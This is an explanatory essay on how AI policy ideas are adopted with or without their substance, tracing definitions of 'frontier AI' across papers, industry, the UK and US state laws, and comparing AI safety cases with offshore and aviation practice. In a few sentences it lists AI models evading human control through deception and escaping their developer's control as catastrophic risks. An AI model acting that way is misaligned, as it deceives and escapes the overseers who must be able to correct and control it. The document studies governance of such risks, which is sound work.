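# Fidelity of adoption in AI policy: when a label is taken up without its substance

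## What it means to adopt a policy idea, and how adoption can differ from the proposal

AI strategy research, which many of its practitioners now call AI governance research, studies how governments, companies and international bodies should handle increasingly capable AI systems. It mostly produces proposals. One is that developers decide in advance which dangerous capabilities in a model would require them to add safeguards. Another is that regulators demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Uptake is any use of such an idea by a government, international body or company, in words or actions.

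Governments have taken up many AI policy ideas since 2023. The United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute that year to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they meet certain duties under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. All of these use vocabulary that researchers coined or popularised, but how much of the research was adopted with it varies from case to case.

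### Why anyone counts uptake

Researchers can judge a medical treatment by counting deaths in a trial, but they have no comparable measure for a proposal to prevent a disaster from AI systems that do not yet exist. If no disaster comes, the proposal may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. Authors and funders who want to know within a few years whether the work was worth funding therefore look for the proposal's terms in a statute or in the name of a new office. Such cases are easy to find. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, cites "general-purpose AI" as a cornerstone category of the EU AI Act and "frontier AI" as the term around which the British government organized its 2023 summit.

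*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) is the standard text on how new practices spread. Rogers notes that "change agents", people whose job is to get others to adopt something, usually judge their own performance by the rate of adoption. He warns that this rate becomes "an ambiguous index" when adopters alter the innovation heavily. Older surveys had a worse problem, because they recorded stated intentions to adopt and so may have counted adoptions that never happened.

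Miscounting adoptions also makes it harder to learn whether a policy works. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) point out in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* that when a health or social programme shows no effect, an evaluator who has not checked what staff delivered cannot tell a bad programme from a good one carried out badly. Likewise, if a government abandons safety cases as useless, evaluators will need to check whether it ever required one before concluding that safety cases don't work.

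### Five parts of a policy idea

A policy idea has a label, the word or phrase people know it by, and a substance, which is everything else. The substance has four parts, which a smoke-free rule for restaurants will illustrate.

| Part | What it settles | The restaurant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label | What people call it | "Smoke-free" |
| Definition | What it covers | Any enclosed space where customers eat, including a roofed terrace |
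| Core components | What somebody must do | Nobody smokes in that space at any hour; there is no smoking section |
| Force | Who is bound, and with what penalty | The owner, who pays a fine for each breach |
| Purpose | What it is for | Keeping other people's smoke out of the lungs of staff and customers |

A core component is a part of a proposal that its authors say is necessary for the intended effect. Having no smoking section is a core component because smoke drifts and waiters would have to walk through it.

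Each part can change while the others stay the same. If a city council drops roofed terraces from the definition, the wording of the ban doesn't change, but half the tables are exempt in summer. If a council turns the fine into a recommendation, only the force changes. Purpose is the hardest part to check from outside. If an owner bans lit cigarettes because the fire insurer requires it, the restaurant is at first as smoke-free as any other. But when the insurer drops the condition in return for sprinklers, the owner allows smoking again.

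Definitions can also change after adoption, even if the legislature does nothing. LawAI observes that courts in many jurisdictions read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may understand "frontier AI" differently than specialists do.

### Label and substance, kept or lost

Setting the label against the substance gives four outcomes.

| | Substance kept | Substance lost |
|---|---|---|
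| **Label kept** | Faithful adoption: "smoke-free" on the door, and nobody smokes inside | Adoption in name only: "smoke-free" on the door, and smoking tables at the back |
| **Label lost** | Unlabelled adoption: no sign, but the house rules forbid smoking inside | No adoption: no sign, and people smoke where they like |

Counting mentions of a term does not separate laws that adopt an idea's substance from laws that use only its label. Suppose ten states consider an idea. Six use its label in a law, but only two of those six require its core components. Three more require the components under another name, and one does neither. A count of mentions gives six adoptions, and a count of substance gives five. The totals are close, but the count of mentions includes four states that did not adopt the substance and misses three that did.

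Both kinds of error occur in practice. Rogers recounts Charters and Pellegrin's year-long study of four American schools that had adopted "differentiated staffing", a scheme for dividing up teachers' roles. For most of the staff, the innovation was "little more than a word" that meant different things to different people and nothing to some. Rogers also describes the reverse, which he calls pseudo-re-invention, where an organisation gives an innovation a new name but changes nothing else of importance, because it wants the credit or because a local product is easier to sell locally. Havelock's survey of 353 American school superintendents found that "locals say that innovation is local", and politicians have at least as much reason to make that claim.

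People use labels inconsistently in AI policy, which makes it more likely that an idea will be adopted without its label. A LawAI review collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and found that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. A search for one of these terms will miss laws that regulate the same systems under another.

The table is cruder than the world, since substance comes in degrees and most real cases fall somewhere between its columns.

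### Fidelity, adaptation, dilution and reinvention

Fidelity is the degree to which the adopted version keeps the core components of the original. The term comes from research on health and social programmes, where Carroll and colleagues treat it as adherence to what the designers prescribed: the content of a programme, how often and for how long staff deliver it, and how many of the intended people it reaches. (Investigators there can sit in on sessions or keep logs of hours; for laws the usual method is to compare provisions.)

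Under this definition, adaptation fits an idea to its new setting while keeping its core components, and dilution removes or weakens a core component. Changing a rule's definitions or force can therefore also dilute it, if people no longer do the essential thing in places where the proposal relied on them to do it. For example, the council that exempts roofed terraces has diluted the smoking rule, while a council that prints the sign in two languages and collects the fine through the licensing office instead of the police has adapted it.

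Reinvention is the broader and more neutral term. Rogers uses it for the degree to which users change an innovation while adopting and implementing it, for better or worse. Bui (2013), in *What is being Reinvented?*, collected more than a dozen rival definitions of reinvention and its near-synonyms. Glick and Hays, for example, limit the term to modification of a core innovation, while Hays, writing alone, limits it to deliberate changes. *A modified theoretical framework to assess implementation fidelity* describes a narrow use of "adaptation", meaning tailoring to local circumstances, and a broad one that also includes reinvention. The narrow sense is more useful here because it distinguishes tailoring a policy from removing its substance.

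Adopters commonly change what they adopt, at least in Rogers's examples, which are old and mostly American. In a national survey of schools that took up innovations from a federal network, 56 per cent of adopters implemented only selected aspects, and a fifth of adoptions involved large changes. In California, 55 of 104 adoptions by mental health agencies involved reinvention. Diffusion researchers had long treated such changes as noise and so had not looked for them.

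Rogers expects adopters to reinvent an innovation more when it is complex, when it is a general concept with many applications, and when its elements form a "loose bundle" from which an adopter can take one and leave the rest. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which family doctors, by their own account, were almost twice as likely to follow clear and detailed guideline recommendations as vague ones. Many proposals in AI strategy are general concepts with loosely bundled elements, so this evidence suggests that adopters are likely to change them.

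Research agencies tend to see changes made during adoption as distortion, while adopters tend to see them as improvement. Rogers reports a national survey of American schools, by Berman and Pauly, in which innovations that a school had reinvented were more likely to last. He attributes this to their better fit. But he also reports that the innovations usually changed substantially while the schools changed very little, so the reinvented innovations may have lasted because they no longer required much of the schools.

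Political scientists discuss adoption in terms of policy transfer, which *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines as the use of knowledge about policies, institutions and ideas from one political setting to develop those of another. In an earlier article, Dolowitz and Marsh set out degrees of transfer, which Stone (2003) restates as copying, emulation, synthesis and hybridisation, and inspiration. Copying reproduces the text or technique unchanged. Emulation keeps the approach but uses new provisions, hybridisation mixes several models, and in inspiration the original policy does little more than prompt action. In what may be the purest case of copying, reported by Rogers, ten American states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 complete with its three serious typographical errors.

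The scale measures overall closeness, so it cannot distinguish a near-copy that omits a trivial clause from one that omits a clause the policy depends on. It also assumes that the original policy is in force somewhere. A proposal in a research paper usually is not in force, so an official who wants to adopt it has only a description to work from.

### Decoupling

Dilution weakens the written text of a policy, so a careful reader can find it by comparing the proposal with the law. Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does, or between what it does and the result it claims. An example of the first kind of gap is a restaurant that posts a full smoking ban on its wall but puts out ashtrays after ten at night.

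The concept comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a theoretical article on why organisations have so many offices, policies and programmes with little bearing on their daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt the structures their society regards as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so, whether or not the structures work. They called these taken-for-granted prescriptions "myths". The usual explanation before then had been that the structures made organisations more efficient.

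Once an organisation has adopted a formal structure, its general rules fit particular jobs badly, and rules from different sources contradict one another. Close inspection would only create a public record of these inconsistencies, so the organisation lets its work diverge from its formal structure. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and make inspection ceremonial. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments accept credentials at face value because checking would be costly and might unsettle everyone. A funder who counts labels accepts them in much the same way.

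Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, research and development units and government bureaucracies. A state institute that studies the risks of AI has features of the last two, which is a reason to look for decoupling there but not evidence that it exists. Meyer and Rowan did not equate decoupling with fraud. They thought the good faith that ceremony produces might sometimes be the best way to get people to do their best, and they took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations serve society worse overall.

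Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the familiar gap between policy and practice had drawn attention away from a gap between means and ends, which they considered more prevalent and more consequential. An organisation with this second gap does what its policy requires, but the practice has little to do with the goal. For example, a restaurant may ban indoor smoking and every customer may comply by smoking in the doorway, beneath the kitchen's air intake, so that the cooks breathe as much smoke as before. Bromley and Powell attributed this gap to growing pressure on organisations to be accountable and transparent, which makes it harder to adopt a policy and ignore it. Where the link between means and ends is unclear, they expected monitoring to make organisations more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and often divert resources from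 their core goals.

American export controls of the 1990s show how a rule can fail to serve its goal even when officials enforce it as written. The controls on "high-performance computers" began at a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and according to LawAI the regime still grew less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. LawAI calls the general problem governance misspecification, in which a legal term stands in for a goal but diverges from it. An adopter can faithfully carry out a proposal that has this flaw, so high fidelity does not make the proposal right.

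### When author and adopter disagree about the core

Telling adaptation from dilution requires knowing which components are core. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a systematic review of guidance in public health, found that such guidance commonly allows changes to "discretionary" components but not to core ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest identifying the core components by asking the designers or, preferably, by component analysis, which compares outcomes across versions of the programme to see which parts affect them. If the core components are unknown, they say, the adopter needs to keep the whole programme.

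In an invented but realistic case, researchers propose that no developer may release a powerful AI model until an outside body has tested it for dangerous capabilities. A legislature then passes a law on "pre-release testing" under which developers run the tests themselves and publish the results, with penalties for false statements. The researchers call this dilution, because independence was the point of the proposal and a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to test gently. The legislature's staff consider the law a sensible adaptation. They see testing and publication as the core of the proposal, and they argue that few outside bodies have the skill to run the tests, that outsiders would need access to trade secrets, and that publishing the results lets any expert object.

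Asking the designers which parts of a policy are essential favours the researchers, because they designed it. Component analysis would be fairer, but it requires counting the harms in places with and without outside testing, and nobody can observe those harms in time. Requiring adopters to keep the whole proposal also favours the researchers, but by that standard a change in the number of days' notice would count as a failure, and the ten states that copied California's typing errors would count as fully faithful.

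The expert panel in *How can we adapt complex population health interventions for new contexts?* doubted that anyone can separate a programme's core components from the rest, and wondered why a programme would contain activities that did not support its theory of change. Panellists saw the parts as dependent on one another, and the testing law supports this view. Self-testing is worth much more if the law also gives outsiders enough access to repeat the tests, so whether independent testing is essential depends on what else is in the statute.

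The distinction is still useful, but outcomes cannot settle whether a change is a dilution, so the verdict depends on the researchers' own theory of how the idea works. If they wrote that testing fails without independence, the law is a dilution. If they mentioned outside testers as one possible arrangement, it is an adaptation. If they did neither, the case should be recorded as "undetermined". Whatever the verdict, the legislature may still turn out to have been right. In a review of 25 years of research on such programmes, cited in *A modified theoretical framework*, Dusenbury and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet established when adaptation improves results and when it reduces effectiveness.

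The account of a proposal's core also has to be written before the proposal is adopted. Authors who define the core afterwards have an incentive to shrink it so that they can present a weak law as a success in grant applications, and people who dislike the law can just as easily inflate the core.

Some fields define in advance what counts as adopting an idea. When British hospitals took up Schwartz Center Rounds, an American scheme of staff meetings about the emotional side of care, a legal contract between the American and British organisations set out the core components, as did contracts with individual healthcare organisations. *The origins and implementation of an intervention to support healthcare staff* credits this clarity with helping to maintain fidelity. Its investigators observed 42 Rounds in Britain and discussed the local changes with mentors and experts there, who thought the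 changes were peripheral and unlikely to matter much, though nobody had rigorously tested that judgment.

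## The word kept and its definition changed: frontier AI

Researchers brought the term "frontier AI" into use in 2023, and within three years a group of AI companies, the British government and three American states had adopted it with their own definitions. The researchers meant models that might be dangerous, the companies and the British government meant models at least as good as the best available, and the states mean models trained with more than a certain amount of computing.

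The researchers had themselves suggested a computing test in an appendix, using the same number that the states later enacted, so calling the change dilution would be too simple.

### Models that could be dangerous

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest early definition. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and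 evading human control through deception.

The definition includes the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. A definition limited to models with proven dangers would apply too late. They did not think any model then in use qualified, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might.

The definition leaves out narrow models, however dangerous, such as a program built only to search for toxic compounds. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned that whoever builds such a program intends or at least foresees the harm, so more targeted laws can deal with it.

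Two months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, had already defined the term as models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" that also differed from others in scale, design or mix of abilities. Some of the July paper's 24 authors still preferred a test based on pushing the limits of capability. They pointed out that a test based on danger requires someone to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone can tell whether the rules apply to it. The July definition is still the better baseline for later versions because it came with proposed rules and a reason for having them.

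### Models at least as good as the best

In the same month, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large machine-learning systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can do many kinds of task. This definition still requires breadth, but it replaces the danger criterion with a comparison to existing models.

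Taken literally, "exceed" excludes even the most advanced existing model, which cannot exceed itself. Only a new model that surpassed all the others would count, and only until it became one of the existing models. The Forum was writing a membership rule (members had to develop and deploy frontier models and show a commitment to safety), so it had little need for precision.

The British government defined frontier AI when it invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its introduction for the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government's companion paper, *Frontier AI*, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

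"Today" could mean October 2023 or the date on which the definition is applied. If it means October 2023, the threshold is fixed and a great many later models meet it. Under the other reading, a model can be frontier AI in spring and lose the status by autumn without changing. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* describes the models that fit "as of October 2023", which suggests that the threshold changes over time.

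Danger was no longer part of the definition of frontier AI, but it shaped the summit's agenda. The summit concentrated on misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It also covered some narrow systems, on the grounds that nobody could know how general the riskiest AI would be. A dangerous biology tool could therefore be discussed at the summit even though it was not frontier AI. This works for a two-day meeting, whose organisers can choose what to discuss, but in a statute the definition determines who has legal duties.

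### Models above a number

When American state legislators took up the word "frontier", a federal order had already set a numerical threshold. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by their potential for serious harm. Until the Commerce Department worked out technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single pieces of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

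President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the larger number remained in use. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the order. The figure had been a placeholder for a danger test, but the states made it the definition.

California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a frontier model as one that is general in its output, adaptable to many distinct tasks, and trained on broad data using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That total includes computing for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Apart from the computing threshold, the definition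 is close to that of a foundation model in the 2023 paper.

Danger appears at the next step, in the "catastrophic risk" that developers have to manage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states define this risk in virtually identical terms, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, counts three kinds of event: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. This list includes three of the four examples from 2023 and omits disinformation.

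New York initially set its own test. As the governor first signed it in December 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered certain models of "similar or equivalent capabilities" whose computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That provision addressed distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Of the state provisions, it came closest to testing what a model can do.

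On March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amendment that repealed and replaced the first text. The new text follows California's definition of covered models, which has no provision for distilled models.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Its thresholds are "materially identical" to those of the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated. California's act is already in force. The Illinois act and New York's amended act take effect on January 1, 2027.

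All three states add a second threshold that the 2023 paper did not have. The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York first set this threshold at $100 million of spending on computing, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the switch to revenue narrowed the group.

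A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales yet would be a frontier developer under the Illinois bill if it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would not have to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk, because that duty starts at $500 million in revenue. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to spare less-resourced developers, but they also saw it as a merit of a computing threshold that anyone who could afford so much computing could probably afford to comply, as this start-up could.

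### The European version: a presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, took up a similar idea without the label. It has a category of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, nearly the same as the Bletchley definition of frontier AI.

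The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. (A later section, on the negotiation of the Code of Practice, covers what counts as a systemic risk.) EU officials can therefore override the threshold, whereas in the three states crossing it determines whether a general model is a frontier model.

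### Four systems, five tests

The four systems in the table show where the definitions part company.

The first is a hypothetical narrow biology model that can design more dangerous pathogens and took 10²⁴ operations to train. The second is a model with the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has not published that figure, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The third is a leading model of 2026. Its training compute is assumed to be 3 × 10²⁶ operations, since developers rarely disclose the figure. The fourth, also hypothetical, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. It took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, performs about as well as GPT-4 did, and in tests gave a novice usable help with a biological weapon.

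| Test | Narrow biology model | GPT-4's compute | Leading 2026 model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible danger (July 2023 paper) | Out: narrow | Out, on the authors' view of the models of the day | In | In |
| Frontier Model Forum | Out: narrow | Out: others are ahead | In when new | Out: others are ahead |
| Bletchley summit | Out, though within the summit's scope | In by the standard of 2023, out by that of 2026 | In | In by the standard of 2023, out by that of 2026 |
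| California, New York, Illinois | Out: narrow, and too little compute | Out: a fifth of the threshold | In, if the assumed figure is right | Out: a twentieth of the threshold |
| EU systemic risk | Out: not general-purpose | In by presumption | In by presumption | Out, unless the Commission designates it |

The accuracy of the estimates matters more in some cells than in others. If the GPT-4 figure were too high by a factor of two, the model would be at the European threshold, but the figure would have to be too low by a factor of five for the model to reach the American one.

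All the tests cover the leading model, which is the case legislators had in mind. They all exclude the biology model. The 2023 definition already excluded it, so the exclusion did not result from the states' use of computing instead of danger as the criterion. The states did drop the executive order's lower threshold for biological models, which this model exceeds tenfold.

The open-weight model is the hard case because it has the property that the July 2023 definition was about, yet only that definition covers it without relying on an official's decision or an old measure. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for more legislation. The first version of New York's legislation would have covered the open-weight model if its developer had spent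 more than $5 million distilling it from a frontier model.

### Whether the number is a fair substitute

The defence of the threshold starts from the legal requirement that an agency's regulations be concrete enough to give notice to the people they bind, as Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining "Frontier AI"*. A developer can tell from its training plan whether training will pass 10²⁶ operations, but it cannot tell in advance whether the finished model will be able to help somebody make a nerve agent.

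Anderljung and colleagues agreed that their own definition was too imprecise for regulation, and wrote that a legal one should let a developer know before training whether the rules apply. One simple option in their appendix is to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of computing, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (floating-point operations), as having the potential for dangerous capabilities. They liked that such a threshold is simple and objective. They also wanted a clear exemption below it, so that small developers and academics would not have to worry, and estimated that a model at the threshold would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. On this evidence, the states did what Anderljung and colleagues had suggested.

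But the appendix also lists problems with a fixed threshold. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing yields more capability every year. If, for illustration, the computing needed for a given capability halved each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in July 2023 would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in July 2026. It would be just as dangerous at an eighth of the threshold. The appendix suggests a threshold that falls by formula as new models do better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation.

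They also worried that a developer could openly release a model just below the threshold and somebody else could train it further. They suggested light requirements on the open release of models up to one or two orders of magnitude under the threshold. The states address part of this problem by counting the computing used for later modifications towards the total. If a company downloads a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of its own, the total passes the threshold, and on a natural reading the company becomes a frontier developer. The firm that published the original weights still has no obligations.

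None of the three state definitions includes the falling threshold or the rules for open release. The Illinois bill has a state agency recommend updates in yearly reports starting in 2029, and the legislature would then have to act on them. Even rulemaking can be slow. Van Arsdale and Frazier give estimates from several federal agencies that range from six months to over four years, with an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration, though small changes to a definition might go faster.

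Users can also make a finished model more capable without further training, by giving it tools or finding better ways to prompt it, and no change to the compute threshold would account for these gains. Anderljung and colleagues described such gains at length and said that the scope of frontier AI should over time reflect features other than compute.

Law needs a measurable test, but that test need not be a fixed number alone. The EU combines a number with a power to designate models below it. Van Arsdale and Frazier see another precedent in generic drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration approves by comparing them with drugs already on the market, much as a relative definition of frontier AI would compare models with one another. But officials with discretion may stretch a category over time, a danger that Anderljung and colleagues call "regulatory creep", and an American agency that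 defined the term without clear authority from Congress could lose in court. The states chose a number that gives more certainty but becomes outdated.

By the authors' own account, using computing power as the measure was an adaptation, since they had suggested it without making a definite recommendation. But they suggested it because it tracked danger, and a fixed number tracks danger less well the longer it goes unchanged. If the three thresholds are still the same in 2030, "dilution" will be a more accurate term than "adaptation".

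### The objection to the word itself

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich argues nobody should use the term "frontier AI", whatever its definition. Helfrich says it feeds hype and helps its promoters turn attention from the harm existing systems do to people now to hypothetical future catastrophes. The image of a frontier also recalls colonial conquest.

Supporters of the term had partly answered the point about attention before Helfrich made it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that frontier regulation should be one part of a broader portfolio. The British government said much the same about bias, misinformation and job losses, but it assigned them to other processes and kept them off the main agenda at Bletchley. Helfrich objects to this sorting of harms, although the organisers could have drawn up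 the same agenda under the heading "advanced AI". The statutes give the critique some further support, since disinformation was on the 2023 list of dangers but the Illinois bill does not count it among catastrophic events.

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, offers a more practical defence. Its author finds "frontier AI" very helpful for work on the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that AI governance should not focus on those models alone. This defence does not answer the criticism of the term's colonial imagery, but it suggests that the term does most harm when a law about the leading models is mistaken for a law about AI in general.

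### The powers that stayed behind

Anderljung and colleagues wanted a definition that governments could attach powers to, and they proposed three groups of powers. First, experts and other interested parties would develop safety standards, which could later become binding. Second, regulators would see what developers were doing through disclosure, reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The third group would get developers to comply, through voluntary certification, an authority with power to punish, or licensing.

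The proposals for visibility fared best. American states are converging on laws that require developers to write and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois's bill also gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

None of the three states requires a licence to train a frontier model or release it widely. In the 2023 version, a developer might need government permission for a wide release, as a drug company does for a new drug. It might need another licence for training, because thieves can steal a model before its release. But Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive, and that it would be warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. The absence of licensing alone therefore does not mean the state laws diluted the proposal.

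The loss of any outside say over release matters more. Under the paper's minimum standards, the results of a risk assessment should determine whether and how a developer deploys a model. New York's mid-2025 bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York later repealed that text and replaced it with one modeled on California's act, which contains no such bar. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. California's governor had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the bills that followed dropped its provisions on developers' liability.

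Illinois has restored part of the outside scrutiny that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. A large developer there must hire an independent auditor, and under the senate's version neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own published framework, whereas the researchers wanted outside experts to examine the models.

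The developer writes its own framework. Under the Illinois bill, the company defines the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of catastrophe and describes how it weighs its assessments when deciding on a release. The state can penalise a company that breaks its framework or misleads the public about it. Anderljung and colleagues had asked for standards set through a process that companies did not control, because they expected self-regulation alone to be insufficient. The bill lacks this core component, so a company that sets itself a weak standard and keeps to it has met the duty.

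## The method kept and its demands changed: safety cases

Illinois has an auditor check whether an AI developer followed its own safety framework, but nobody has to show that the framework was any good. Engineers in other industries deal with that problem by writing a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe, and giving it to somebody whose job is to find fault with it. Researchers proposed the method for frontier AI in 2024, and AI companies soon wrote versions of it into their policies. These versions mostly keep the written argument but mostly leave out the outside reviewer with the power to reject it.

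### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an aircraft has a pipe of very hot air close to its fuel tanks. The top-level claim is that the risk of a fire there is tolerable. The argument might be that fuel does not reach the pipe and that, if it did, an extinguisher would put the fire out. Maintenance records are the evidence for the first claim, and a test of the extinguisher is the evidence for the second. A reviewer checks whether the two claims, if true, would make the risk tolerable, and then whether the records and the test support them. If the records show a leak every few years, the argument depends entirely on the extinguisher.

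Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take their definition of a safety case from Britain's Ministry of Defence and divide it into four components: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope listing the conditions under which all of this holds. They insist that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case. The writer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, and reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

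Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by showing that they had followed prescribed designs. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to assess the whole system. Britain's nuclear industry had been using safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases.

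### Piper Alpha and the power to refuse

In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, the central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance.

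Some respondents complained that formal acceptance of safety cases went further than the rules for chemical plants on land, which had to send HSE a report on their hazards. Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore division, replied in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the onshore reports only had to give information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. He thought it inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then take no position on whether it had succeeded.

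The company had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and reduced them to the lowest level reasonably practicable. It could leave a risk alone only if it could prove that removing the risk would cost far more than the risk warranted. HSE also needed people who could judge such arguments. Its offshore division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, with a target of about 400 by April 1994.

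The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The owner of a mobile drilling rig, for example, must submit a safety case at least three months before moving the rig into British waters to work there, and may not move it until the authority accepts the case. For oil and gas, that authority is HSE acting jointly with a government minister. If the authority later wants revisions, it must give reasons and allow at least 28 days. If the revisions don't satisfy it, it can suspend the safety case, and the rig must then stop operating. The company can appeal to the minister against certain decisions.

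Once a safety case is accepted, the company that wrote it must also follow the procedures it describes or risk prosecution. The company must review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and material revisions take effect only once the authority has accepted them. Anyone planning a new production platform must also notify the authority of its design, and anyone converting a rig to production must do so early enough for the authority's comments to influence the design.

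### A safety case that had become paperwork

The hot pipe in the example comes from a real accident. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a pipe at about 400 degrees in a bay without a fire suppression system. The aircraft had a safety case, completed in 2005, because the armed forces had made them compulsory three years earlier.

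*The Nimrod Review* (2009) was Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. BAE Systems had carried out the first two phases of the safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team had carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and had deliberately not told its customer how many. The fire hazard from the pipe was both open and unclassified, and the project team later marked it "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of its reports.

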